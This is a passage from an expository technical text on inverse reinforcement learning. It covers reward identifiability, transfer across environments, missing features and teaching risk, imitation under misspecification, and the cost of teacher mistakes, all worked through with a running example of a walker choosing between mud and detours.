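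The gates are a small case of a general result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). The paper studies an *entropy-regularized* teacher, which values some randomness in its actions as well as reward. Such a teacher is imperfect in much the same way as the neighbor who takes the back street on 88% of rides. This makes it more informative, because how often it chooses each option shows how much better one is than the other, whereas a flawless teacher's choices show only which is better. For the neighbor, the difference in reward between the two streets is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

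Even so, the complete policy of such a teacher doesn't determine the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that for *any* choice of a number v(s) for each state, the reward

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

makes the policy π optimal. Here λ measures how much the teacher values randomness, and T gives the transition probabilities. The first term comes from the teacher's behavior. The other two are potential-based shaping, with −v as the potential.

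Counting the unknowns also shows that the policy doesn't determine the reward. On the grid with 16,384 cells and four moves, a reward for every cell and move has 65,536 numbers. The policy gives three independent probabilities per cell, or 49,152 numbers, which leaves 16,384 undetermined, one for each cell. More demonstrations can't reduce this number because the count already assumes the learner knows the policy perfectly. Cao and colleagues describe the difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. In the example, the learner can't tell whether the walker dislikes the gate or what comes after it.

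*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that this matters less to someone who uses IRL only to imitate the teacher than to someone who wants to find out what the teacher cares about.

### How learners choose among the rewards that fit

A learner that has to act must still choose one reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual rules for choosing and points out that none is guaranteed to pick the true one. The choice often makes little difference in the original environment, but in a new one it can determine what the learner does.

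*Maximum margin* methods favor rewards that leave a wide gap between the teacher's action and the next best, as Ng and Russell did. If a plain step costs 1 and a mud step costs c, the gaps in states 300 and 301 are 100c − 300 and 301 − 100c. The smaller of the two is largest at c = 3.005, which happens to be the true cost. But if the learner saw only the detour in state 300, the gap would keep growing with c, and the rule would choose the highest mud cost in the reward class. After the field shrank to 50 cells, that learner might still take the detour.

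Sand appears in none of the gaps, so the margin doesn't affect its weight. Methods that also prefer small weights set that weight to 0. The learner then treats sand as better than dry ground, which has a penalty of 1 per step, and crosses the field from every starting place. If the true penalty for a sand cell is 5, this adds about 125 to the average walk's total penalty.

The result also depends on how the designer wrote the features. Suppose the weights measure the *extra* penalty for a surface compared with a plain step. A zero weight then makes sand equivalent to dry ground, so the learner crosses only when the detour is longer than 100 steps, and its mistakes add about 80 to the average walk. Both learners agree in the muddy field and prefer small weights, but this difference in convention makes them behave differently on sand.

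*Maximum entropy* methods, which find the most random behavior that matches the teacher's totals, get no information about sand either. Neither the teacher nor the learner meets any sand in the muddy field, so their sand totals always match and fitting leaves the weight on sand at its starting value.

In the gates example, a common version of maximum entropy IRL gives a definite answer that can be wrong. It assumes that the probability of a route depends on the sum of its rewards. Cao and colleagues show that this is like assuming that all states have the same value, as if the teacher were shortsighted. With equal values, the last two terms in their formula add only a constant, and the first term assigns the whole penalty to the red gate, so the learner ends up in the bog after the swap.

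*Bayesian* methods start with a probability for every reward in the class and update these probabilities with the demonstrations. Untested weights keep their initial probabilities. If the designer considered every penalty between 1 and 9 per sand cell equally likely, they remain equally likely after any number of muddy walks. Planning with the average of 5 would be correct in this example, but only because the designer guessed well. More importantly, the probabilities show that the estimate for mud is precise and the estimate for sand is not, so the learner can request a demonstration on sand before crossing it. A learner that keeps only a single list of weights lacks this information.

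*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) also uses an average, planning with the center of a bounded set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. This avoids extreme choices such as the highest possible penalty for mud. But the center depends on where the designer places the bounds, so the reward for sand is still a guess.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit with an *anchor*, which fixes the average reward of the actions in each state in advance and so selects one reward from all those that fit. Economists often use such conventions, for example by giving one action a reward of zero. If the anchor sets the average to zero in every state, the bog's reward must be zero because only one action is available there, so the learner again assigns the penalty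 to the red gate. The reward transfers only if the anchor is correct, or at least harmless in the new environment.

Hao and colleagues then ask how to use limited data once the anchor is fixed. The obvious method estimates the reward in the old environment and plans with it in the new one, so any error in the reward estimate carries over into the plan. They propose solving both steps as one system of equations, which removes the largest effect of that error. Their experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory. Their method makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't determine which of the rewards that fit the data is the true one.

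Restricting the reward class is another way to choose among rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well. If the reward may depend only on the state, it can't include a penalty for taking a particular gate, so the learner has to explain the walker's avoidance of the red gate by a penalty on the bog. A small reward class can therefore both reduce the number of demonstrations needed and improve transfer. But if the walker avoided the red gate because it was hard to open, the restriction would make the learner fully confident in the wrong reward.

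### Watching the teacher in a second environment

It is safer to see what the teacher does after the paths are swapped. If the teacher now takes the red gate, that one demonstration shows that the teacher dislikes the bog rather than the gate, which no number of demonstrations in the first environment could show.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough in general, if they are sufficiently different. So can one environment with two teachers who discount the future at different rates. Rolland and colleagues turned the first condition into one that is easy to check. Each teacher's policy leaves one unknown value per state, so two teachers leave 2|S| unknowns. Both must have the same reward, which gives one linear equation for each state and action. The equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix

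(I − γ₁T₁ₐ  I − γ₂T₂ₐ), stacked for all actions a,

has rank 2|S| − 1. T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the transition tables for action a in the two environments, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. The rank counts the independent equations. In a grid with 100 cells, the condition held when moves failed 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other.

The remaining constant doesn't change which policy is best in tasks that never end, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total. In the walker's world, where walks end, this is true only if the walker keeps receiving the constant after getting home. Otherwise, adding 1 to every step's reward would make the reward for a plain step zero, and the learner would take the detour from everywhere.

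The condition can never hold when the teacher can't control part of the state, such as the weather. Two walkers who differ only in whether they enjoy sunshine will act identically in every environment where neither can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of teachers can then identify the reward. But the learner may not need to know the missing part of the reward to choose well, so they also derived a weaker condition for transfer. A reward that fits the observed teachers is certain to work in a new environment exactly when watching the teacher there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

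In one experiment, a random wind pushes the agent as it moves through a grid of 400 states. After watching four teachers act under different winds, the learner planned perfectly for a new wind, although the reward it had found was not the true one. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, two teachers in different environments left the reward ambiguous, but it transferred to a market with shocks at least 15 times as large. Limiting the reward to a weighted sum of three features (sales, remaining capital and new investment) removed the ambiguity, and the learner recovered the weights exactly.

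### How different the environments must be

These results assume that the learner knows each teacher's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses a two-state example to show that satisfying the rank condition may not help when the number of demonstrations is limited. The teacher wants to be in one of the two states. In the first environment, chance alone determines the next state. In the second, the teacher's actions change the odds very slightly. The rank condition holds however small that change is.

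Suppose a learner gets the reward backwards and thinks the teacher wants to be in the other state. This reward fits the first teacher perfectly, because that teacher's actions make no difference. It fits the second teacher almost perfectly, so with finite data the learner may not notice the mismatch. In a third environment, where actions determine whether the agent stays in the good state, the learner will prefer to leave it.

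Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle. The rewards that fit one teacher form a flat set, like a line on a sheet of paper, and the rewards that fit the other teacher form another. The true reward lies where the two cross. If they cross at a wide angle, a small error in either line moves the crossing point only a little. If they are nearly parallel, the same error moves it a long way. In more dimensions there are several such angles, called *principal angles*. The first is always zero because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how well it fits either teacher, so they use the second.

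They prove that if each teacher is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then planning with that reward in any other environment loses at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ · sin²(θ₂/2))

where θ₂ is the second principal angle and η and σ depend on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it means that the reward has to fit the teachers four times as closely. By the paper's bound, the number of demonstrations grows with 1/ε̂², so the learner needs 16 times as many.

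In a related result, a reward learned from only one teacher transfers approximately to environments whose dynamics are close to the original. The possible loss grows with the largest principal angle between the original and new dynamics. This is consistent with the walker example, where the learned penalty for mud was good enough for modest changes in the field.

The guarantees are too loose for planning data collection. For the usual kind of randomness in the teacher, rewards of size up to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a λ of 1, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the worst case. Their experiment supports the general pattern. Two teachers acted in a grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind, and the learner received between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. When the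 winds were stronger, and the teachers' environments therefore differed more, the learned reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

### Learning from surprises

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that faces many tasks over time, as a household robot might. A person has one fixed reward that the learner doesn't know, and each task adds a known reward of its own. The fixed reward might cover driving courteously, for example, and a task's reward might cover parking successfully. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If that policy would earn over ε less than the best one, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best behavior. Otherwise the learner gets no demonstration. The aim is to limit the total number of surprises, even if an opponent picks the tasks.

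The learner keeps an *ellipsoid* (a stretched ball) that contains every list of weights still possible, and it chooses actions using the weights at the center.

1. The center rated the learner's policy at least as high as the person's, but the true weights rate the person's higher by more than ε.
2. The learner can therefore cut the ellipsoid through its center and discard the half in which the learner's policy looks better.
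3. It draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. With d weights, the volume shrinks at least by a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))), or about 15% with two weights.
4. Weights within ε/2 of the true ones always survive, so the volume can't shrink forever.

With every weight between −1 and 1, the number of surprises is at most

2d(d+1) · log(4√d/ε)

For two weights and ε = 0.1, this gives at most 48 surprises over any number of tasks, and for 64 weights about 48,000. When the reward is linear in features, the bound doesn't depend on the number of states. Amin and colleagues also show that on some sequences of tasks, any learner will have a number of surprises proportional to d·log(1/ε), so any bound must depend on d.

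This guarantee is useful because the learner doesn't have to identify the reward. If the field is muddy every day, the learner may never find out the penalty for sand, but it doesn't need to. When sand first appears, the learner may make a mistake, and the demonstration then narrows the range of possible penalties. The total number of significant mistakes is limited, but the first one could still be serious. The guarantee also depends on the person noticing when a proposed policy is bad.

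The bound assumes that the person shows a complete policy. If the person shows single trajectories, the learner collects a batch of them before each cut, and the bound also grows with 1/ε². The person has to start each demonstration in the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration from the usual starting point might never reach that state.

A learner that can choose the tasks can learn much more about the reward. Amin and colleagues give each state two options, to stay forever or to move to a reference state with a known reward, and vary a known reward for staying. The person's choice in each state shows whether its hidden reward is above or below a threshold. Each round halves the range of possible rewards for all states at once, so seven rounds locate every reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

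The figure of seven demonstrations depends on what counts as a demonstration. Here, one demonstration in a world with 1,000 states shows the person's choice in 999 of them, so seven contain about 7,000 state-action pairs. Varying the tasks removes the ambiguity about the reward, but learning a separate unknown reward for every state still takes several choices per state.

### Choosing where to watch the teacher

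A designer can usually choose only among a few environments, and demonstrations are hard to collect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method for this case. The learner first watches the teacher in each available environment in turn. When its estimate of the reward is good enough, it estimates where it would learn most about the most uncertain parts of the reward, and watches the teacher there next.

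The paper proves that the loss in any environment, including one the learner has never seen, has two parts. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, which is faster than the bound by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour implies. The second comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce it. For example, demonstrations in muddy fields with no sand can't reveal the reward associated with sand.

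The researchers tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 trajectories from one or more of 10 environments, then acted in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100. In the first set, all 10 environments differed to a similar degree. In the second, some were much alike and others very different.

| Learner | Similar degree of difference | Mixed differences |
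|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward learner, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Single robust policy, several environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Reward learner, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learner, chooses environments from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, the reward learner did worse than the cloner in new environments, even though transfer is supposed to be reward learning's strength. The features were only labels for states and actions, so the learner had no short list like "mud and plain steps" to restrict its guesses, and it could assign the penalty to the gate instead of the bog.

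Using several environments helped far more than learning a reward. In the first set, a single policy trained to imitate teachers in varied environments came close to the best reward learners. In the second set, that policy did no better than the reward learner with one environment, and choosing the environments well made a large difference.

In a separate test with 100 random mazes, a learner that chose its own mazes from the start did as well with 20 trajectories as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the teacher couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze with blocked goals, the teacher wanders at random, which shows more clearly than a successful walk to a goal that it has no preference among the ordinary cells.

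All of these environments were small enough to solve exactly, and the teacher's degree of randomness was known. The method also has to solve a planning problem for each environment whenever it updates the reward, which would take a lot of computation with many large environments.

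## What happens when the learner's features leave out something the teacher cares about?

So far the walker's reward has depended only on plain steps and mud, and the learner has known about both. Now suppose that in every state whose number ends in 7, the detour crosses a lawn. The teacher dislikes walking on lawns, so each one adds a penalty of 100 to the walk. The learner's map shows the length of every detour and the mud in the field, but not the lawns.

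### Ten mistakes without a warning

Crossing the muddy field still carries a penalty of 300.5. In the lawn states, the teacher therefore takes the detour only up to state 197, where the detour's penalty is 297, and crosses the field from state 207 on. In all other states, the teacher behaves as before.

The learner sees the teacher take the detour in state 300 and the mud in state 301, and concludes that a mud cell counts as between 3 and 3.01 steps. It then wrongly takes the detour in ten states: 207, 217 and so on up to 297. Neither demonstration involves a lawn, so the learner can't tell that anything is wrong. Averaged over all starting places, the mistakes add only about half a step to a walk, but from state 297 the learner's walk counts as 397 steps instead of 300.5.

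If the teacher also shows state 257, where it crosses the mud, no mud penalty is consistent with both demonstrations, because this crossing requires a penalty of at most 2.57 and the detour in state 300 requires at least 3.

Adding a lawn detector to the learner's features fixes this. The learner then only has to learn the penalty for crossing a lawn, and two more demonstrations narrow it down enough. The detour in state 197 shows that the penalty is at most 104, and the mud in state 207 shows that it is at least 93. Any penalty in that range leads to the best action in all 1,000 states, so the learner needs four demonstrations in total.

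A table learner doesn't have this problem, because it stores "mud" for state 257 like any other entry, and what it learns about state 300 doesn't change that entry.

### Noticing that something is missing

A learner that assumes a flawless teacher can tell that its features are inadequate when no price fits the demonstrations, but only if the demonstrations cover the right states. Twenty random demonstrations have an 18% chance of including at least one of the ten states where the learner goes wrong. To produce a contradiction, they must also include a detour from a higher-numbered state, and they include both only about 10% of the time.

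Consistent demonstrations can lead to more mistakes than contradictory ones. If the teacher happens to show the detour in state 256 and the mud in state 257, the learner puts the cutoff between them. It then makes 44 mistakes instead of ten, even though its explanation fits every demonstration it has seen.

Many methods assume that the teacher sometimes errs, which makes a missing feature harder to notice. In the model from the first section, the teacher picks an action with probability proportional to exp(αQ). With α fixed at 1, even the best-fitting mud penalty gives the choices in states 257, 300 and 301 a joint probability of only about e⁻⁴³, so something is clearly wrong. But if the learner also fits α, the best-fitting value is below 0.01, and the learner concludes that the teacher picks actions almost at random.

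*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a test. The robot estimates the reward weights together with a number β, which plays the same role as α. If β is low for every weight vector, none of the rewards the robot considers explains what the person did. The magnitude of the weight vector must be fixed for this to work, because doubling the weights and halving β leaves the predicted behavior unchanged.

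One example of the test uses a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features are efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop.

- After a computed, perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, the robot finds the right weights with the highest β.
- After a person's less precise demonstration of the same goal, it finds the right weights with a moderately high β.
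- After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which isn't among its features, its belief spreads almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest β.

A robot that finds a low β for every reward can stop and ask what the person meant. If it instead updates its beliefs as usual, a demonstration with β = 0 leaves its weights unchanged, so it effectively ignores the person.

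Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that some reward in the class may explain an input fairly well even though the person wanted something else, so the learner mistakes the effect of the missing feature for noise. This is more likely with a flexible reward class, and detecting it then takes much more input. The location of the errors can also help distinguish a missing feature from noise. A careless teacher in the walker's world would err mostly near state 300, where the options are almost equal, but this teacher always crosses the mud in state 207, apparently wasting 93.5.

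### How much a missing feature can cost

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) bound the loss in performance that missing features can cause. The true reward of a state s is a weighted sum of its features, w*·φ(s), with w* scaled to length 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix they call the learner's *worldview*. In the simplest case, A deletes some features, but it can also blend several into one.

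Some differences between feature totals disappear when they pass through A. These are the vectors v with Av = 0, and together they form the *kernel* of A, the learner's blind spot. If the totals of two policies differ only by such a vector, the policies look the same to the learner, however many demonstrations it sees. Haug and colleagues define the *teaching risk* as the largest amount of true reward that a hidden difference of length 1 can carry:

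ρ(A; w*) = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Geometrically, teaching risk is the cosine of the angle between the reward weights and the learner's blind spot. It is 0 if nothing the learner misses affects the reward, and 1 if the reward depends only on things the learner misses. With weights of −0.8 on mud and −0.6 on lawns, a learner that sees only mud has a teaching risk of 0.6.

Suppose the learner matches the teacher's feature totals to within ε, as far as it can see them. Then its true total reward differs from the teacher's by less than

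ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*)·D

Here D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a difference lying entirely outside the blind spot. If A only deletes features, σ(A) is 1.

The proof separates the difference between the two policies' totals into a visible part and a hidden part. The visible part has length less than ε/σ(A), so it lowers the reward by less than ε/σ(A), as in Abbeel and Ng's proof. The hidden part has length at most D, and at most a fraction ρ of that length counts toward the reward, so it lowers the reward by at most ρD. More demonstrations reduce ε but leave ρD unchanged.

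The risk also depends on the units of the features. If the walker's three features are plain steps, mud cells and whole lawns, with penalties of 1, 3.005 and 100, hiding the lawns gives a risk of 0.9995. If each lawn instead counts as 50 cells with a penalty of 2 each, the risk is 0.53. The behavior is the same in both cases, and D changes with the units, so the risk alone is a poor guide to the size of the loss.

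Haug and colleagues also prove that whenever the risk is above zero, the teacher's best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. In the lawn example, the teacher crosses the mud from state 207 but takes the 300-step detour from state 300. To a learner that can't see lawns, swapping these choices would save 93 steps and cross just as much mud, so no mud penalty can justify both choices.

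That proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. With finitely many states and actions, the set has corners, and the result can fail. If the teacher's penalty for a lawn were 1 instead of 100, the teacher would act as if there were no lawns, and the learner could explain every choice even though the risk is above zero. A companion theorem shows that if the risk is small, the teacher's best policy is nearly optimal under some reward the learner can express.

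### When the best demonstration is not the safest

A teacher who can't change what the learner sees may do better by demonstrating something other than the best behavior. Haug and colleagues show this with a row of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each walk starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. The learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell. That cell's reward is zero, so the teaching risk is 1, the maximum.

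The best policy goes to the right end and then alternates between the last two cells, for a long-run average reward of 0.75 per step. Its mirror image goes to the left end and gets −0.75. Both policies visit the middle cell at the same times, so a learner that matches what it sees could choose either.

Now suppose the teacher demonstrates a lesser policy, which goes to the middle cell and then alternates between it and the cell to its right, averaging 0.25. The learner may again pick the mirror image, but that policy loses only 0.25 on average. The lesser policy is safer to demonstrate if the teacher wants to limit the worst outcome. It brings no gain on average, because a learner that tosses a coin between a policy and its mirror image has an expected total of zero whichever policy the teacher demonstrates.

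### Teaching features before behavior

It is better to shrink the blind spot. Haug and colleagues propose an algorithm, TRGREEDY, in which the teacher first teaches features and then behavior:

1. The teacher has a fixed list of features it can teach, such as sensors that a robot could carry or quantities that a person could learn to watch.
2. It computes how much each feature would reduce the teaching risk, and gives the learner the one that reduces it most.
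3. The learner adds this feature to its worldview and trains a policy that matches the teacher's feature totals, for example with Abbeel and Ng's method.
4. The teacher and the learner repeat this for as many rounds as they can afford.

The problem only makes sense if the list of features the teacher can supply is limited. If the teacher could supply any feature, it would supply the reward itself.

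They tested this in grids like Abbeel and Ng's. With 100 regions, they gave learners random worldviews of every size from 1 to 100 features. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, as the bound suggests, but many learners did well at fairly high risk, so the bound is too pessimistic for most cases. High risk also did less harm when the discount factor was close to 1, because a learner can then do well if it knows of a single good region, even a distant one. With a lower discount factor, it has to know which good regions are close.

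In a smaller grid with a few high rewards and a few obstacles, TRGREEDY usually chose a feature for one of those regions first. In a test on 100 random grids with 70 random features to choose from, it clearly beat choosing at random. Another method, which simulates the learner's training with every remaining feature and keeps the best, did slightly better but took far longer. That method also requires knowledge of how the learner learns, while TRGREEDY requires only knowledge of the learner's blind spot.

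To do this, the teacher needs to know its own reward weights, and people who teach by demonstration often don't know theirs. A teacher who knows that lawns matter, but not how much, could still ask for a lawn detector.

### Why not give the learner every feature?

A designer could try to avoid missing features by including everything that might matter, but the learner may then need more demonstrations. In the walker's world, suppose the designer doesn't know about lawns but suspects that some detours are unpleasant, and lets the detour's extra penalty depend on the last digit of the state's number. The learner then has a separate cutoff for each digit and needs two demonstrations for each, or 20 in total. With a separate penalty for every state, it would need as many as a table learner.

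| What the learner's reward can depend on | Best-chosen demonstrations | States it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain steps and mud | 2 | 10 |
| Plain steps, mud and lawns | 4 | 0 |
| Plain steps, mud and the last digit | 20 | 0 |
| A separate penalty for every state | 1,000 | 0 |

With random demonstrations, the extra features slow learning even more. After 20 of them, the learner with the digit features is still undecided in nearly 60% of the states, compared with 9.5% for the learner that considers only steps and mud. The 20 demonstrations are spread over ten cutoffs, so they narrow each one down only a little.

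According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the choice of features strongly affects which rewards a robot can learn at all, even if it combines them with a neural network. But the more numbers describe a state, the more human input it takes to tell apart the rewards that fit (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, 2020).

FERL addresses this by starting with a short list of features and adding one only when the robot needs it. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. The robot estimates β, and if β is below a threshold, it asks the person to teach the missing feature directly. The person does this by giving *feature traces*, moving the arm each time from a state where the feature is strong, such as right above the laptop, to one where it is absent.

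The feature has to decrease along a trace, so every state should have a higher value than every later one. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, therefore gives 741 comparisons, and ten such traces give more than 7,000. The robot trains a small neural network on these comparisons and adds its output to the list of features with a weight of zero. Then it uses the original push to set the weight. In the walker's world, a teacher would show what a lawn is by stepping off one, and the learner would still need states 197 and 207 to set the penalty.

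Bobu and colleagues tested FERL on a real arm with seven joints, in three tasks with one missing feature each. They compared it with a neural network that learned the reward from whole demonstrations, using the known features and 27 numbers describing the positions of the joints and objects. FERL received up to ten traces, and the network up to ten demonstrations. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data and improved steadily with more, while the network's did not improve steadily. The comparison seems fair because the demonstrations were longer than the traces and the researchers had chosen them to be informative, although the network might catch up with far more data.

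In a second study, 12 people taught features in a simulator, and rewards built from their features were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations. But the researchers told the participants which features to teach, and all of them had a technical background. It is less clear whether people can work out for themselves which feature a robot lacks, or teach an abstract one such as comfort. The number of traces also grows with each missing feature. The comparison in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) gives FERL ten traces per missing feature, so a robot that lacks three needs 30 before anyone teaches it how to weigh them.

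Newer work starts from a longer list of features and looks for those the demonstrations neglected. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on the observation that a feature varies little across demonstrations when the person is paying attention to it. If the cup is always upright but passes the laptop at very different distances, the person either doesn't care about the laptop or didn't attend to it. The robot compares this variation with simulated examples, and a language model removes features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then names the feature in doubt and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

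In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible rewards. Without the explanation, more demonstrations made the reward worse, by 0.018 if the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 if it first showed its current behavior. These changes are small, and the explanation was always about the right feature.

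*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with questions about which of two movements the person prefers. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the doubtful ones, and assumes the probably irrelevant ones have weights near zero. In simulations with 20 combinations of neglected features, its behavior after five questions scored 13% higher on average than with the standard method. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a case with two neglected features. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as doubtful, it discarded a good weight and performed worse at first.

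Common sense about which features are irrelevant thus makes a long list more practical. But neither method can find a feature that isn't on the list, so a robot with no concept of lawns would never ask about them.

### Would copying the behavior avoid the problem?

A cloner limited to cutoff rules makes the same ten mistakes after the same two demonstrations. It has no lawn feature either, and no cutoff on detour length reproduces the teacher's policy. A cloner with separate cutoffs for detours with and without lawns would need the same four demonstrations as the reward learner.

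The table learner avoids this problem because each state's number determines whether it has a lawn. But if a gardener closes the lawns on some days and puts up a sign that only the teacher can read, state 257 looks the same to the learner every day, and even a table learner can't copy the teacher there.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where no policy in the learner's class equals the teacher's. Examples include a self-driving car that can't recognize the hand gestures a human driver sees, and a robot whose limbs differ from a person's. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, so it should choose the ones that lose the least reward.

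In the walker's world, a learner limited to one cutoff disagrees with the teacher in at least ten states. A cutoff at 300 reaches that minimum and loses 0.52 per walk on average. A cutoff at 286 disagrees in 20 states but loses only 0.41, because it avoids the two lawns with the largest penalties. Copying the teacher as closely as possible leads to the cutoff at 300. To find the better one, the learner has to know how much reward its mistakes lose.

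Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first ask how many demonstrations are enough if computation is free. Their method STILE knows the dynamics and looks for the policy in its class Π whose visits to states and actions are closest to the teacher's. With N demonstrated state-action pairs, its loss is at most about

(3/(1 − γ))·min ‖d^π − d^E‖₁ + (1/(1 − γ))·√(log|Π|/N)

The first term measures how far the best available policy's visits, d^π, are from the teacher's, d^E, and doesn't shrink with more data. The second contains the logarithm of the size of the policy class. STILE isn't practical because it compares every pair of policies, which is impossible for neural networks. Jia and colleagues (2024) constructed problems where any learner needs a number of questions to the teacher or trials in a simulator proportional to the size of the policy class, even if the teacher answers with the exact value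 of an action.

Their practical method, GUITAR, therefore needs another condition. Roughly, for any reward, the learner's policy class must contain a policy that improves on the current one nearly as much as the best possible actions would. Like other adversarial methods, GUITAR improves a reward and a policy in turn, but the learner practices from selected starting states instead of from the beginning of the task. With unlimited teacher data, the loss from the learner's limitations grows in proportion to the episode's length instead of its square.

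The analysis assumes that the learner's reward class contains the true reward. The learner may be unable to see lawns while it walks, but its reward must be able to penalize walking on them during training. If it can't, the learner above has no reason to prefer the cutoff at 286, and practice doesn't help because the reward never penalizes walking on a lawn.

The experiments tested where the learner should practice. In one, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, and a barrier blocked the route the teacher had taken. Practicing from the teacher's states helped little because the learner couldn't reach many of them. With GUITAR, the learner practiced from states visited by a policy it could follow. Of the methods that used practice, only GUITAR solved the task. In other tests, the learner's limb lengths and joint ranges differed from the teacher's. Cloning did poorly throughout,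 and GUITAR learned faster than a standard IRL method. However, in these main experiments, GUITAR's starting states came from the best policy the learner could have followed, which a designer would not normally have.

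## Do small teaching sets make mistakes more costly?

A teacher's error can mislead a learner as badly as a missing feature can. Suppose the walker's teacher shows the detour in state 300 as planned, but then mistakenly takes the detour in state 301 too. This wastes only half a step. But a learner that assumes a flawless teacher concludes that a mud cell costs at least 3.01, and it now has no upper limit on the cost. It takes the detour in state 301, but the demonstrations don't determine what it should do in the 699 states above that. If it picks the highest cost in its reward class, as a maximum-margin rule would, and that cost is 10 or more, it takes the detour everywhere and loses 245 per walk on average.

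A table learner that sees all 1,000 states copies the same slip into one entry and is right everywhere else.

### Rare but large failures

The teacher has far more chances to make a mistake with the table learner, though. Suppose it shows the wrong action in 1% of its demonstrations, whatever the state. The table learner's 1,000 demonstrations then contain about 10 mistakes, and it loses about 2.9 per walk as a result. The reward learner's two demonstrations are both right 98% of the time, in which case it loses nothing. Otherwise, it can lose up to 245 per walk if the mistake was in state 301, or up to 45 if it was in state 300.

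The average of these worst cases is also about 2.9. A mistake made in state 301 carries over to every state above 300, and one made in state 300 carries over to every state below 301, so either learner is wrong in any given state about 1% of the time. With the small teaching set, the loss is occasionally large instead of steadily small, which matters a good deal to someone who trains a single robot.

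Slips usually cluster in close calls rather than spreading evenly, and the best teaching sets consist entirely of close calls. A teacher who follows the exp(αQ) model from the first section, with α = 1, picks the worse option 38% of the time in each of states 300 and 301, so both demonstrations are right only 39% of the time. The same teacher gives the table learner only about 1.4 wrong entries on average, nearly all in close calls where mistakes hardly matter.

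### What protection costs

Brown and Niekum's method leaves out redundant demonstrations, which would protect the learner if the teacher slipped. A demonstration of mud in state 310 adds nothing to one in state 301. But if the teacher slips in state 301, the demonstration in state 310 still limits the cost of a mud cell to 3.10, which leaves 8 states undecided instead of 699.

If the teacher slips in state 310 instead, the cost has to be at least 3.10 and at most 3.01, so a learner that assumes a flawless teacher can't find a reward that fits. A noise-tolerant learner can look for the cost that contradicts the fewest demonstrations, but it needs enough correct demonstrations to outnumber the slip. Showing states 300 and 301 three times each is enough to correct any single slip, and raises the count from two to six. If 1% of demonstrations are slips, this lowers the chance of a wrong limit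 from 2% to 0.06%. The table learner needs about 5,000 demonstrations, five per state, for a 99% chance that every entry is right.

Designing the learner to allow for errors doesn't help without extra demonstrations. If it sees only the detour in states 300 and 301, it still has no evidence that mud is ever worth crossing.

Repeating demonstrations works poorly for close calls. With a 38% slip rate, the teacher would have to show each of the two states about 100 times to make the majority right in both with 99% certainty. Showing states farther from the cutoff takes far fewer demonstrations. In states 290 and 310, the chance that this teacher slips at all is about one in 10,000. This leaves the 19 states between them undecided, all of them close calls, so it loses a little accuracy but requires no additional demonstrations.

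Random demonstrations happen to include some redundancy. Of 20 random walks, only two set the learner's limits, and the other 18 can help outweigh a mistake.

### Teachers with a declared error

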